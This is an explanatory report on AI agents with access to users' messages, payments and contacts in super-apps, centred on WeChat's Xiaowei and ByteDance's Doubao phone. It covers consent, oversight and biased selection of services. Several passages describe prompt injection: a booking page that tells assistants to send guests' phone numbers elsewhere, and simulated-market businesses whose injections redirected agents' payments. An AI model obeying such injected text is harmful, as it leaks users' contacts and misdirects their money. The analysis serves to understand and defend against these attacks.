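# AI agents with access to a user's messages, payments and contacts: oversight, consent and manipulation

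## What changes when one agent can read messages, spend money and reach contacts

An AI agent is a software system, usually built around a large language model, that answers questions and also takes actions for a person, such as sending a message, booking a taxi or paying a bill. In 2026 several technology companies began to run agents inside apps that already held people's conversations, money and contacts. WeChat's Xiaowei and Meta's Muse are two examples. Both are platform agents, meaning that the company behind the agent also runs the platform it acts on. An outside agent comes from another company and operates the platform for the user.

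Many of these agents work in super-apps. A super-app, such as WeChat from the Chinese company Tencent, combines messaging, payments and many outside services. WeChat has 1.3 billion monthly users, according to a 2026 trade-press article, PYMNTS's *How China's Super-App Ecosystem Is Accelerating AI Adoption*. Outside businesses reach those users through mini-programs, small apps that open within WeChat without separate installation. Restaurants can take bookings through them, and hospitals can offer appointments. *What WeChat Knows* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) cites 928 million monthly users of mini-programs in September 2024. A super-app also holds a social graph, the record of whom a user knows and how they interact, including who shares their group chats, who answers quickly and who sends money to whom.

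Agents with this kind of access could gain many users at once through apps people already use. According to PYMNTS, Alibaba's Qwen assistant had reached 300 million monthly users across the company's shopping and payment apps by early 2026. Qwen handles a purchase through to payment with Alipay, but the user gives the final confirmation.

An agent with this much access is useful only so far as it is aligned with its user, meaning that it pursues what the user wants and would endorse, rather than another party's aims or a misreading of the request. Whether it does so depends partly on oversight, which is the user's ability to see, stop and reverse what the agent does. Consent concerns who agreed to the agent's actions, what they agreed to and how specifically. A permission is a standing grant, such as access to all messages, while an approval prompt lets the user accept or refuse a single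 action, such as a payment. Manipulation is influence that bypasses or exploits a person's judgment. The platform may manipulate the user through the agent, an outsider may turn the agent against its user, and the agent may pressure the user's friends.

### Super-apps before agents

Some of these problems are older than agents. Plantin and de Seta (2019) argued in *WeChat as Infrastructure* that WeChat first grew as a platform, by letting outside developers build on it, and then became as large and indispensable as infrastructure. They open with a 25-year-old DJ in Shanghai who lost her smartphone in December 2016. She could not tell her friends, her parents panicked because she had stopped answering on WeChat, and she could not buy food or take a cab because she usually paid with WeChat Pay, the app's digital wallet. Her evening illustrates lock-in, since losing one login cut her off from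 both her friends and her money. Another interviewee, a Beijing resident who refused to use WeChat, had seen a leaflet in which a village government offered disabled people free entry to tourist resorts, provided they had a WeChat account and a smartphone. These anecdotes do not establish how common such trouble was.

Businesses face a more technical kind of lock-in. Developers write mini-programs in Tencent's own variants of web languages, and the code does not run outside WeChat. In *Super-appification*, van der Vlist, Helmond and colleagues (2024) surveyed 41 super-apps worldwide and found ten that host mini-programs in a similar way. They cite an October 2022 fire at a data centre of KakaoTalk, the South Korean super-app, which disrupted grocery deliveries, payments, taxis and messaging for days. They also call super-apps "choke points within the platform economy", a phrase from *Media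 power in digital Asia* (Steinberg, Mukherjee and Punathambekar, 2022).

Tencent deliberately combined messaging with payments early on. When it introduced WeChat Pay in 2013, it had to persuade people to enter their bank details in a chat app. At Chinese New Year in 2014, it let them send one another red envelopes, the customary holiday gifts of cash, as attachments to chat messages. People who sent them were in effect recruiting their friends to the payment service. Plantin and de Seta credit the feature with making users familiar with the wallet.

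WeChat encrypts its traffic with its own protocol, so outsiders long had to guess how much the super-app's operator could see across its services. Wang and colleagues reverse-engineered that protocol and examined what the app sent to WeChat's servers while they used 104 popular mini-programs. They found detailed browsing data in 76.0% of the network traces they decrypted, and in 89.7% of the traces from 40 health-related mini-programs. For one shopping mini-program, the data included the full name of a pair of shoes, the search that led to them and the time of the click. Neither users nor developers could opt out. The team used an account registered to a US phone number, so the results may not apply exactly to accounts in mainland China.

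Citizen Lab's *Should We Chat?* (2023), an earlier network analysis, found that WeChat's messaging functions generally sent only the data they needed to work, and that the most fine-grained tracking came from mini-programs. The mini-program results therefore don't show that Tencent mines every chat.

The operator of a super-app also has powers that it may never use. Priyanka, Ortwein and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust the Super-App*, studied MAX, a Russian state-backed super-app. From inside the app's own process, they could take screenshots of a mini-program (31 successes in 35 attempts with the more reliable method), including a login form as somebody typed into it. The app could also read what mini-programs stored on the phone, insert code into them and, because it supplies the login tokens, pose as the user. The researchers found no evidence that MAX captures screens in normal use.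 But they attribute these powers to the design of super-apps in general, since Android treats a super-app and all its mini-programs as a single app. The permissions that a user grants to a platform agent may therefore describe only a small part of what the company behind it could do.

There is less evidence on the remaining concern, control over which services people see. WeChat users find mini-programs through the app's own search engine, which gives Tencent an opportunity to favour some over others. Van der Vlist and colleagues recommend monitoring whether hosts put their own services ahead of those of outside businesses, but do not measure it. In *Super Apps and the Digital Markets Act*, Vezzoso (2024) asked whether EU competition rules for the largest platforms could cope if WhatsApp grew into a super-app, and concluded that they had potential but would need traditional antitrust law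 alongside them. This control matters more with an agent, because someone who asks it to book something may see a single choice instead of a list of search results they can scroll through.

### A dinner for five

Suppose that a user of a super-app asks its agent to arrange dinner with four friends, book a table and collect each person's share of the bill, which comes to 120 euros. Five people eat, so a share is 24 euros. The user's account pays the restaurant 120 euros, and four requests should bring back 96. Step by step, the agent's work might look like this:

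| Step | What the agent reads | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the guests | The contact list and the group chats | Selects four people |
| Find a date | Recent messages with each friend, for plans and absences | Writes to the four friends and proposes evenings |
| Choose a restaurant | The friends' replies, older messages about diets or allergies, and past restaurant payments as a guide to price | Searches mini-programs and picks a place |
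| Book the table | The restaurant's terms and free tables | Gives the restaurant a name, a phone number, the size of the party and perhaps an allergy |
| Pay the bill | The bill, the user's balance and saved cards | Pays 120 euros |
| Collect the shares | The friends' payment accounts and incoming transfers | Sends four requests for 24 euros each, and reminds anyone who has not paid |

The user's one-sentence request left many decisions to the agent. If the contact list has two Marias, the agent must pick one. The user also didn't say whether the agent may tell the restaurant about a friend's allergy, or how firmly it may chase someone for 24 euros. Some mistakes are harder to undo than others. Restaurants usually accept a cancellation, but money sent to the wrong person comes back only if that person or the payment company returns it. A tactless reminder can't be taken back once a friend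 has read it.

*iOSWorld* (Jang, Woodside and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on jobs of this sort, using 26 imitation iPhone apps built around one fictional user. The user's friends appear as chat partners, payees in a bill-splitting app and senders of email. One task is to reserve a restaurant table for two at seven o'clock. Another is to work out the user's running habits from exercise records, check the weather and message the running group. The best configuration, which used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, passed 82% of the tasks confined to one app and 37% of those that spanned several. Newer models have since replaced it, so the percentages matter less now than the way one run failed. Working from screenshots alone, the agent prepared a food order but got stuck on a small payment-confirmation control. It used its remaining steps there and never opened the chat app for the other half of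 the task. An agent arranging the dinner could similarly invite the four friends but fail to book a table.

### Six permissions and nine flows

The dinner involves three domains: messages, money and contacts. In each of them the agent can read and write. Writing here means sending a message, paying or requesting money, or changing the contact list and passing a contact's details to somebody else. That makes six permissions, and a careful user could think about each one before granting it. But what the agent reads in any domain can shape what it does in any domain, so the permissions combine into 3 × 3 = 9 possible flows:

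| The agent reads | and acts in messages | and acts in money | and acts in contacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Messages** | Answers a friend's question about the date | Lowers a friend's share because she wrote that she would skip the wine | Saves a new phone number that a friend mentioned |
| **Money** | Tells the group chat who has not paid | Checks the balance, then pays the bill | Adds somebody who often splits bills with the user to a "close friends" group |
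| **Contacts** | Invites the four friends | Sends requests to the friends' payment accounts | Merges two entries for the same person |

Three of the nine flows stay within one domain, and the other six cross from one domain to another. With *n* domains there are 2*n* permissions, *n*² flows and *n*(*n* − 1) crossings. If the user also let the agent read and write in a medical mini-program, permissions would rise from six to eight and crossings from six to twelve. Three separate agents, each with one domain and no channel between them, would have no crossings.

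People have always made these crossings themselves, as when someone reads a message and then pays, or notices a missing transfer and decides not to mention it. An agent can make them without anyone looking, under permissions that the user granted one at a time. Banning all crossings would not solve the problem, because the dinner depends on some of them. The agent has to go from contacts to messages to send the invitations, and from contacts to money to collect the shares. But a welcome crossing and an unwelcome one can require exactly the same access. For example, an agent that can privately thank a friend for her 24 euros can also tell the whole group that her payment failed.

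Even without an attacker, a personal assistant with broad access may carry information from a setting where sharing it was appropriate into one where it is not. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) treats this risk as a matter of contextual integrity, the theory that sharing information is proper when it fits the norms of the setting it came from. It also mentions a startup whose agent inadvertently disclosed confidential information about a possible company acquisition in 2025.

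Permissions may be weaker evidence of a user's agreement than they look. Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Position*, describe a July 2025 update in which Google automatically gave its Gemini assistant access to Phone, Messages and WhatsApp data, whether or not the user had turned on Gemini's activity setting. A user can therefore have a permission on record without having decided to let the assistant access their messages, let alone where the contents may go next.

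Outsiders can exploit crossings too. A language model receives the user's request and the material it looks up, such as messages, web pages and restaurant descriptions, as one stream of text, and it has no fully reliable way to tell which parts are instructions. In a prompt injection, an outsider puts an instruction in material the agent reads, and the agent follows it. For example, the restaurant's booking page might tell AI assistants to send every guest's phone number to a certain address to hold the table. An agent that mistook this for part of the booking would leak the user's contacts. Prompt injection differs from a dark pattern, an interface design that leads people to choices they would not otherwise make, because it gives the agent an instruction rather than arranging a choice. The attacker doesn't need a password, only a way to place text where the agent will read it. In a messaging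 app, anyone able to send the user a message could do this.

Mireshghallah and Li list prompt injection among the ways agents leak private context. They reviewed 1,322 papers on AI and privacy from leading conferences between 2016 and 2025, and found that less than 8% of the research dealt with leaks through agents or two other neglected types of incident. Much of the work on agents that hold personal data is therefore very recent.

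The damage an injection can do depends on what else the agent can reach. *Multimodal-SEA* (2026), a benchmark for attacks that deceive agents through text, images and other media, illustrates an extreme case. Its simulated personal assistant can look up contacts, send messages and make calls. It also has access to family information, identity documents, bank cards and payment passwords, and its replies go straight to whoever wrote to the owner. A commercial product need not give its agent this much access. For instance, a wallet can carry out a payment without showing the password to the model. That would protect the password, but it would not by itself prevent the agent from asking the wallet to pay the wrong person.

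### What users gain when one company runs the whole chain

Splitting the work between companies has drawbacks too. If the dinner were arranged through an independent assistant, a chat app, a booking site and a bank, several of them would need copies of the same data. Mireshghallah and Li note that when people link outside accounts to ChatGPT or Claude, their data often ends up scattered, and they have to delete it by hand to remove it fully. An agent inside the app that already holds the chats and the wallet can manage with fewer copies. The advantage is limited, because those copies can still add up to a very complete record.

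A large host can also impose security on businesses that would not have managed it alone. In 2020 China's national computer emergency centre examined 50 banking apps in the mini-program ecosystem and found that 60% did not encrypt the user data they sent. WeChat has since required mini-programs to send their web requests through its own interface, which enforces encryption. Wang and colleagues, who recount this history, add that WeChat also logs these requests and sends the logs to its own servers. In this case, users could not get the encryption without the logging.

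Integration probably helps most with payments. An established wallet is already regulated and has fraud checks, spending limits and dispute procedures that a new agent company would have to build or buy. Plantin and de Seta describe how China's central bank has, since June 2018, required WeChat Pay and 44 other financial firms to pass their transaction data to a national clearing house. Payments that an agent makes through such a wallet fall under the same supervision. However, the rules predate agents, and a check for stolen cards may not flag a payment made from the user's own account for the wrong reason.

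A platform agent also makes it clearer whom to complain to. If it sends the invitation and the request for 24 euros to the wrong Maria, one company holds the original instruction, the contact entry and the payment record, and the user can complain to that company. With an outside agent, the agent's maker, the booking service and the wallet provider could each blame the others. Having one accountable party helps a lot when a user is trying to recover money, provided that the company will open its records in a dispute about its own agent.

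## WeChat's Xiaowei: an assistant that chooses which services the user gets

Tencent runs both Xiaowei and WeChat, the app it works in, as well as the wallet used to pay for its orders. A user can ask Xiaowei, by voice or text, to change a setting, send a message, make a call or open a mini-program. If the request needs an outside business, such as a café or an airline, Xiaowei can also choose the business.

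### A slow launch

Tencent recruited businesses before users. On 8 June 2026 WeChat published guidelines for developers who wanted its AI to use their mini-programs. Caixin (财新网) reported in *微信智能体将能调取小程序完成交易和服务 首批美团滴滴携程接入内测* (2026) that by 9 June Meituan (food delivery), Didi (ride-hailing) and the travel companies Trip.com and Tongcheng had announced that they were testing the connection. *WeChat opens AI ecosystem to developers* (Cheng, 2026) also lists the retailer JD and KFC China among the first partners. A few days earlier, Chang (2026) had reported in *WeChat to take commands from AI assistants in major shift for Tencent* that WeChat would also accept commands from phone makers' assistants.

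The first users got access within two weeks. On 20 June Tencent's customer service confirmed to Wei that a small test was under way (*腾讯客服：微信正在灰度测试 AI助手“小微*, 韦, 2026). *WeChat begins testing Xiaowei as Tencent eyes a Q3 AI rollout* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Xiaowei relied mainly on WeChat's own language model and passed some queries to one from DeepSeek, another Chinese company. Tencent was then aiming for a public launch in the third quarter.

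It missed that target, but Xiaowei spread to more parts of the app. By 18 October, according to Huxiu's (虎嗅) *微信，静悄悄地AI化* (2026), people in the test could call it up from 16 places in WeChat, including articles, images in chats and Moments, the feed that a user's friends see. Ten days later, TMTPost's (钛媒体) *小微灰度的第130天* cited an outside count of 28. The TMTPost article is labelled as AI-generated, so its details need more caution than the rest. It also reported that the main entrance, in the top left corner of WeChat's home screen, was still open only to some users, and that WeChat had not published their share. The number of entry points is therefore weak evidence of how many people have Xiaowei.

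### How a sentence becomes an order

WeChat's *运行机制*, a page for developers whose title means "operating mechanism", describes an order for coffee in some detail. In the original design it went as follows:

1. The user asks for a latte from a shop called WeStore, with less sugar. The phone sends the request to WeChat's AI service.
2. The AI service loads a package of functions that the shop has supplied. The language model decides to call one of them, *confirmOrder*.
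3. WeChat runs that function on the phone, in an environment separate from the ordinary mini-program. The function identifies the user through WeChat's login, and the shop's own server creates an order.
4. The order details go back to the model, which instructs the phone to show them on a card.
5. The user taps "confirm payment".
6. The phone passes the tap to the model as a message, and the model calls a second function, *payOrder*.
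7. This function gets the payment details from the shop and opens WeChat Pay's checkout. Once the shop's server has reported whether the payment went through, the model has the phone show the result on another card.

According to CloudBase (2026), Tencent's cloud service for developers, the AI selects the function, fills in its inputs and decides when to show a card. For the coffee, it has to match "less sugar" to one of the shop's options. The user can catch a mistake fairly easily if the card shows the sugar level, but it is much harder if the card shows only "latte" and a price.

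Steps 6 and 7 have since changed. According to WeChat's developer change log, *更新日志* (2026), functions that the AI calls have been unable to open a payment since 3 July. They also can't check a payment password, bring up the user's saved addresses, dial a number or share something to a chat. A business must now put these actions on a card or a page of its mini-program, and the AI sends the user there. In the earlier design, the model interpreted the user's tap before calling the payment function, so a misinterpretation could have opened a checkout that the user hadn't asked for. The restriction improves oversight because it holds even when the model misinterprets the user.

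The same update lets a function specify the next function to run. A business can use this to keep steps in the right order. This also gives the business more control over what the AI does after choosing that business.

Reports from the test fit this design. According to Huxiu, Xiaowei stops at the payment page when it orders food or drink, and leaves a Moments post unpublished after helping to write it. It is less clear whether Xiaowei sends messages itself. Tencent's customer service told Wei that it could, while Stanciuc describes it as drafting them. The difference would matter a lot to someone arranging the dinner for five, because a draft addressed to the wrong Maria does no harm until it is sent.

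### Two ways to connect a business

A business can connect its mini-program in automatic mode, development mode or both. Phoenix Tech (凤凰网科技) sets out the official terms in *微信开放平台推AI生态接入指引* (2026), and CloudBase's tutorials cover the technical details.

| | Automatic mode | Development mode |
|---|---|---|
| What the business provides | Permission for WeChat to read the mini-program's source code when it goes in for review | Written instructions, a list of functions and their inputs, the code behind them, and cards to show the results |
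| How the AI uses the service | It operates the mini-program's pages directly | It calls the functions |
| Who describes the service to the AI | WeChat, through its analysis of the pages | The business |
| Extra work for the business | None | Programming, testing and a separate approval by WeChat |

In automatic mode, the AI uses a mini-program much as a person tapping through it would, except that WeChat has studied the source code beforehand. This suits a small restaurant with no programmers, but the restaurant gives up control over how the AI interprets its menu. It may also lose advertising income, TMTPost points out, because a customer who stays in the conversation with Xiaowei doesn't see the pages that carry the ads.

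Development mode lets a business describe its service to the AI in its own words. According to CloudBase's weather-service tutorial, *手写第一个 AI 技能*, the AI reads the written instructions to judge when to use the service. Businesses therefore have a reason to describe their services as suitable for as many requests as possible, much as website owners write for search engines.

WeChat's tests should catch descriptions that lead the AI to misuse a service. Developers can test their work beforehand with an official tool that simulates conversations with users. According to CloudBase's *Connect to wxa-skill-eval Evaluation*, the tool scores whether the service interprets the request correctly, whether it takes sensible steps, whether the answer is correct, and how many of the service's functions and cards the test has covered. CloudBase recommends at least 30 test cases. The tool is for self-testing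 only, and WeChat was to announce its official standards separately. TMTPost gives pass marks of 80 for service delivery, interaction and performance, and 60 for the range of situations covered. All of these scores concern how well a service works once the AI has called it, so the most expensive café in a street could still pass every test.

Early on, few businesses seem to have done the extra programming. After a day with Xiaowei in June, the technology blogger Weixi Zhibei (卫夕指北) found that it still operated many mini-programs by reading the screen (*微信6年来最大改版*). To buy a film ticket, the user had to open the mini-program for the last step.

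It is also unclear who will pay for the computing that each exchange with the AI requires. Cheng asks whether it will be WeChat, the operators of mini-programs or the merchants. In the same article, Fu Weigang, head of the SIFL Institute, a Chinese research organisation, warned that the total cost could become significant if WeChat offered these functions to all its users. Who pays matters to users because, if merchants paid for each call, WeChat would have a financial reason to favour those that paid more.

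### Who gets chosen

If a business turns both modes off, WeChat's AI can neither recommend nor call its mini-program, although people can still open it themselves. Huang's (黄) *微信AI在路上，开发者接入的指引上线了* reports this rule from the guidelines, which formally leave the decision to each developer. But businesses that stay out will lose sales if many customers start to order through Xiaowei, just as few shops can now afford to stay off search engines.

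Two filters limit which services a user hears about, and neither is easy to see. CloudBase gives the example of someone who wants a Sichuan restaurant for four people on Saturday evening, within a set budget. Suppose 40 nearby restaurants would do, 25 of them have connected to Xiaowei, and Xiaowei proposes one. The user doesn't hear about 15 restaurants because they haven't connected, or about another 24 because Xiaowei didn't choose them, for reasons the user doesn't know.

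WeChat has not published how its AI ranks the services that pass its tests, according to TMTPost. There is a reasonable argument for some secrecy, since businesses would tailor their descriptions to a published formula. But Xiaowei could keep the formula private and still show the user the two or three restaurants that came closest to being chosen, with their prices.

In the coffee example, WeChat describes no step at which the user sees the options the AI rejected. That order names a shop, so there was little to reject, but the card would work the same way for an open request. The business that the AI selected designs the card, which shows that business's result. For flights and hotels, Tencent plans for Xiaowei to consult Tongcheng or Trip.com, compare prices and make the booking, as China Economic Review reported in *WeChat to integrate AI agent for food delivery, ride hailing apps* (2026).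 Users can check such a comparison only if they see the prices of the options Xiaowei didn't choose. They might well want to check it, because TMTPost describes Tongcheng as a close partner of Tencent.

The final confirmation doesn't solve this problem. Suppose Xiaowei proposes a coffee for 28 yuan when another connected café nearby sells the same drink for 22. The user sees the proposed café and the price and taps to pay, so they have consented to the purchase. But the tap doesn't show whether they would have chosen this café if they had seen both.

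### Bias that nobody intended

An agent can favour some sellers even if nobody wants it to. Bansal, Hua and colleagues at Microsoft Research (2025) studied this in *Magentic Marketplace*, a simulated market in which language models act for both buyers and sellers. A typical experiment had 100 customers and 300 businesses. Each customer's agent received a request, such as certain dishes from a restaurant with certain amenities. It searched for businesses, exchanged messages with them, received offers and paid for one. Because the researchers had set what each customer wanted and what each business charged, they could compare the agents' purchases with the best ones available. They compared them by welfare, which is roughly the value of the requests fulfilled minus the prices paid.

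The strongest models came close to the best possible result, but only under ideal search conditions, where the agent started with a short list of suitable businesses. They did much worse when they had more options to sort through. All the models were also severely biased towards the first offer they received, so responding quickly gave a business an advantage 10 to 30 times greater than making a good offer did. A business's position in the search results had a less consistent effect.

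Suppose two cafés make equally good offers, and the one whose offer arrives first is 10 times as likely to win the order. The faster café then gets 10 of every 11 orders, or 91%. If it is 30 times as likely to win, it gets 30 of every 31, or 97%. An unbiased agent would split the orders evenly.

The researchers also let some businesses try to manipulate the buyers, for instance with invented credentials or with prompt injections in their offers. Claude Sonnet 4 resisted all these attempts, while several other models sent their payments to businesses that had used injections. This is relevant to Xiaowei's development mode, in which the AI reads text that businesses have written about themselves. WeChat reviews this text before it accepts a service, but the simulated market had no such review.

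It is unclear how far the results apply to Xiaowei, because they come from 2025 models and newer ones may compare more offers before choosing. WeChat's coffee example also includes no competing offers. But if Xiaowei did ask several cafés at once and accept the first good offer, big chains with fast servers would gain an advantage over small shops, even if Tencent did not intend it. As long as the ranking rule is secret, outsiders would find it very hard to tell whether Tencent intended that advantage.

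### What Xiaowei reads

A good choice of restaurant may depend on what the user's friends have written, so Xiaowei's advice is useful partly because it has access to chats. Weixi Zhibei found that in June Xiaowei could already suggest replies in private and group chats based on the conversation so far. TechNode's *WeChat is testing an “AI social” feature that lets two assistants talk first* (2026) reports that in September WeChat began testing a feature in which one user's Xiaowei contacts a friend's.

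Tencent's assurances about chat records come mainly from secondhand reports. Huxiu reports that WeChat first let its AI process public articles and material that users had chosen to forward, and later let it process chat records stored on the phone. According to Huxiu, WeChat does not keep the original data or train models on it. In September, privacy worries became a trending topic on Chinese social media, and employees responded to them point by point.

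These commitments are valuable if Tencent keeps them, but they concern storage and training. They don't settle whether text leaves the phone while the AI works on it, or whether WeChat keeps a summary or a conclusion drawn from it. They also don't limit how the AI may use a message when it reads it. Suppose it reads that the user is late for a train and then proposes an expensive taxi. That could be excellent service or a way to profit from someone in a hurry, and the fare would be the same even if WeChat deleted the message afterwards.

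### Does Tencent have reason to choose fairly?

Tencent has a commercial interest in where orders go. Its marketing services brought in 43.6 billion yuan in the second quarter of 2026, 22% more than a year earlier, according to Huxiu. Huxiu argues that Xiaowei lets WeChat influence which merchant gets a transaction, a decision that users used to make when they searched for a mini-program. Investors evidently expect a lot from Xiaowei, as Tencent's shares rose 10.46% on 2 June, their largest one-day gain in more than three years, after the *Financial Times* reported that WeChat was testing a prototype. Biased choices could therefore be worth a great deal of money, although none of this is evidence that Tencent sells places in Xiaowei's choices.

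But Tencent also needs people to keep using WeChat and to trust Xiaowei with their errands. Fu told Cheng that users still had reservations about letting AI make decisions for them. In Huxiu's view, trust is the main limit on how quickly WeChat can add AI. Tencent's conduct so far fits that view. It kept the main entrance in limited testing for more than four months, removed the AI's direct access to payments and left users to publish posts themselves. Merchants also keep some independence. They still take orders through their own mini-programs, as Meituan and the coffee chain Luckin do, and keep their membership relations with customers.

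We find the argument from trust fairly convincing for privacy and payments, where users would notice a failure and complain, but much weaker for the choice of services. Someone who pays 28 yuan for a coffee may be satisfied and never learn that another was available for 22. Merchants would have more reason to investigate, because a café that Xiaowei stopped recommending could see its orders fall. But according to TMTPost, they currently have no clear way to tell which customers came through the AI.

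WeChat's policies on recommendation can also change. About ten years ago its founder, Zhang Xiaolong, announced that WeChat would not build a store for mini-programs or classify, rank or recommend them. TMTPost reports that in October 2026 some users found a redesigned mini-program page with categories and recommended services. Perhaps most of them welcomed it, since millions of mini-programs are hard to navigate without help. Those who didn't would have had trouble leaving WeChat, because their friends and money were in the same app.

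## The Doubao phone: an outside agent that WeChat and Alipay blocked

Users would depend less on WeChat's Xiaowei if another company's agent could do the same tasks inside WeChat. ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, offered such an agent half a year before Xiaowei's first test. On 1 December 2025, ByteDance and the phone maker ZTE began selling the Nubia M153, a phone with ByteDance's Doubao assistant built into its operating system. A user could ask for a milk tea, and the assistant would open a delivery app, pick a shop and fill in the order. The user then only had to confirm the payment. The assistant worked by reading the screen and simulating taps, so it did not need the delivery company's cooperation.

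The phone was a prototype for developers and industry professionals, and cost 3,499 yuan (about $495). The first batch of roughly 30,000 sold out in a day, according to *当梁汝波带着豆包手机来“敲门”* by the technology column Yinxing Keji (银杏科技, 2026). Within two days, WeChat logged out some owners who had let the assistant operate the app, with a warning about an abnormal login environment. The apps of two large state banks told customers to disable the assistant before continuing, as Lv, Li and Zheng reported in *WeChat, Some Chinese Banking Apps Block Access to ByteDance's New AI Agent*.

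Yinxing Keji counted eight leading apps, out of 23, that restricted the phone. Owners could not log in to Taobao (Alibaba's shopping app), Alipay, Meituan, Pinduoduo or the ticket seller Maoyan. WeChat, the map app Gaode and the ticket seller Damai let owners log in but blocked the assistant from operating them.

WeChat told reporters that it had taken no specific action against the phone and that users might have triggered existing security controls. By January Tencent was openly opposed. Its chairman, Pony Ma, said at the company's annual staff meeting that recording people's screens and sending the recordings to the cloud was extremely unsafe and irresponsible.

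### Taps without a finger

A ZTE employee demonstrated the first phone to China Newsweek at a trade fair in July 2026, as described in *二代豆包手机，开始和腾讯阿里们谈判了* (中国新闻周刊, 2026). When asked for a flight at ten in the evening, the assistant took a screenshot and uploaded it to a language model to identify what the page showed. It then scrolled down and repeated the process until it found a flight. This was slow because every step needed a round trip to ByteDance's servers.

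The taps relied on INJECT_EVENTS, an Android permission that lets software insert taps, swipes and key presses into the system (Sun, 2025). Phone makers normally reserve it for their own system components, so ordinary app-store apps can't get it, but ByteDance got it through ZTE. ByteDance's Doubao team replied to critics that no hacking was involved, that the user had to authorise the assistant first, and that it left payments and identity checks to the user.

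When someone taps the screen, Android sends the tap's location to the open app. A tap injected by the agent reaches the app in much the same form. The agent also uses the owner's own phone and account, so the usual signs of a stolen login are missing. According to *China's Agentic AI Controversy* (Sacks, 2026), banks could not tell the agent's actions from the customer's. An app can still look for indirect signs of an agent, such as the phone's model or unusually regular taps, but these checks can also flag an owner who is using the phone by hand.

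The banks' difficulty is serious because criminals can also use software that taps on a victim's phone. If a bank ignored simulated taps to accommodate Doubao's users, it would find it harder to stop thieves who use simulated taps too.

Other assistants also work this way, using Android's accessibility services, which exist to help disabled people operate a phone. Sacks describes a Chinese think tank's study of six phones with AI agents, in which assistants could see bank card passwords and chat logs without notifying the user. Some phones switched the access off after a task, but others left it on after the assistant had hailed a taxi.

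Users also could not tell where the pictures of their screens went. One owner posted a video in which a bank balance from the phone appeared on other devices logged in to Doubao. An industry expert told a Chinese newspaper that the servers did not store the images or train models on them, but the images still had to leave the phone to be processed.

### What ByteDance switched off

ByteDance backed down within days. The business news account Shenlan Caijing (深蓝财经, 2026) gives the dates in *突发！豆包想操纵手机，被腾讯和阿里们集体“封杀”*, and MEXC's *Doubao Mobile issued a statement regarding adjustments to its AI-powered phone operation* (2025) includes part of the company's explanation.

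- **3 December:** the assistant stopped operating WeChat.
- **5 December:** ByteDance announced a temporary suspension for banking and internet payment apps, as a precaution, although sensitive steps had already needed the user's authorisation.
- **5 December:** it also announced restrictions in games and in schemes that pay users small rewards for repetitive activity.

These restrictions removed much of the phone's appeal. They also suggest that the security complaints were partly justified, at least for banking, though ByteDance may just have wanted to avoid conflict with much larger platforms.

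### Whose consent counts

ByteDance's defenders argue that a phone's owner may read the chats and spend the money on it, so an agent doing these things at the owner's request doesn't need the app's permission. Perplexity, an American AI company, took the same position in its dispute with Amazon, saying that people have a right to choose their own AI tools.

The platforms argue that an app must also agree, because it has obligations of its own. Lv (吕, 2026), in *151款应用拒绝接入豆包手机助手，微信、淘宝、王者荣耀、DeepSeek在列*, sets out the likely concerns. Messaging apps hold private conversations, shopping apps handle disputed orders and refunds, and banks have strict duties to verify who is moving money. Pradeep Reddy Varakantham, a computer scientist at Singapore Management University, was surprised that ZTE had granted such deep access without the app developers' consent, and asked who would be accountable for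 an agent's errors. China Newsweek found no common standard for dividing that liability among the user, the phone maker, the model's developer and the app.

In the dinner for five, choosing the restaurant is a good task to delegate. The user is free to compare menus and prices, and could ask a human assistant to do it. An agent that does this exposes nobody's secrets and commits no money. A restaurant app would lose advertising views, which is a real loss to the business but not a fraud or privacy problem.

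The argument is much weaker for the group chat. To find a free evening, a screen-reading agent would upload images of what all four friends had written, perhaps including a mention of an allergy. The user has a right to read those messages but not obviously a right to send them to ByteDance, and can't consent on the friends' behalf.

Even so, WeChat's consent doesn't replace the friends' consent. Tencent holds the friends' messages, but the friends didn't choose it to decide which AI may read them. Tencent's agent, Xiaowei, can also draw on group chats, so concern for the friends is a reason to restrict every agent, including Xiaowei.

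The platforms' strongest argument for blocking the agent is the 120-euro payment. If the money goes to a fake restaurant, the wallet company must handle the complaint, and its records may show only an ordinary payment by the account's owner. This risk justifies some restrictions, but not a complete ban. The wallet company needs to know that an agent prepared the payment, and the owner needs to check the payee and amount before confirming. Chen Tianhao of Tsinghua University, whom Sacks cites, proposes that an assistant should detect such high-risk steps, pause and hand control back to the user. Another proposal is to process chat logs only on the phone. Together, the two proposals would let an outside agent help with most of the dinner while avoiding the worst risks.

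### Requiring both to agree

On the day the phone went on sale, a Chinese industry body, the Cloud Computing Standards and Open Source Promotion Committee, issued security guidelines for agents' interactions. According to Lv, Li and Zheng, the guidelines bar agents from simulating the user's behaviour to bypass an app's verification measures. They link this to dual authorisation, the rule that an agent needs consent from both the user and the app it operates, and note that a mechanism for it would take time to build. Neither consent is enough alone under this rule, so WeChat can refuse an agent that the user has authorised.

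In September 2026 ByteDance introduced its own version, the Screen Automation Execution Protocol, and released the assistant to consumers. A second phone, the NaviX Ultra, went on sale two days later. Developers could forbid the assistant to operate an app altogether or set limits for particular pages and actions. For example, they could separately forbid screenshots, simulated input or changes to content, according to *豆包手机公布拒绝操作应用清单* (The Beijing News [新京报], 2026).

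The protocol counts developers as consenting unless they refuse, even if they have never heard of it, which makes it a weak form of dual authorisation. For 30 days the assistant could operate only system apps, ZTE's and ByteDance's own apps, and a few others whose developers had agreed in advance, as Jiemian News (界面新闻) describes in *含DeepSeek、微信等，151款应用拒绝接入豆包手机助手*. After that, ByteDance would gradually give the assistant access to every app whose developer had not refused, though developers can still refuse later.

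On 14 October ByteDance published a list of apps that had refused to let the Doubao phone's assistant operate them. Yicai Global's *WeChat, Taobao, Honor of Kings Among 151 Apps to Reject Doubao Phone* (2026) puts the number at 151; the Beijing News counted 153. Tencent's group accounted for 65 and Alibaba's for 23, together 58% of the 151. People can still use these apps by hand on the phone.

WeChat had meanwhile begun to accept requests from other assistants. Under the arrangement that Chang reported in June 2026, the phone's assistant passes a request to WeChat, which itself sends the message or starts the voice or video call. Honor had already enabled this on some phones, and Huawei, Xiaomi, Oppo and Vivo were working on it. Chang does not name ZTE or ByteDance among the partners.

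This is closer to full dual authorisation, because WeChat can identify requests made by an assistant and decides which to accept. The assistant can also send a message without a picture of the chat, though it is unclear what information WeChat gives it. For the dinner, it could send the four invitations, but the link as reported doesn't cover booking the table, paying the bill or collecting each person's share.

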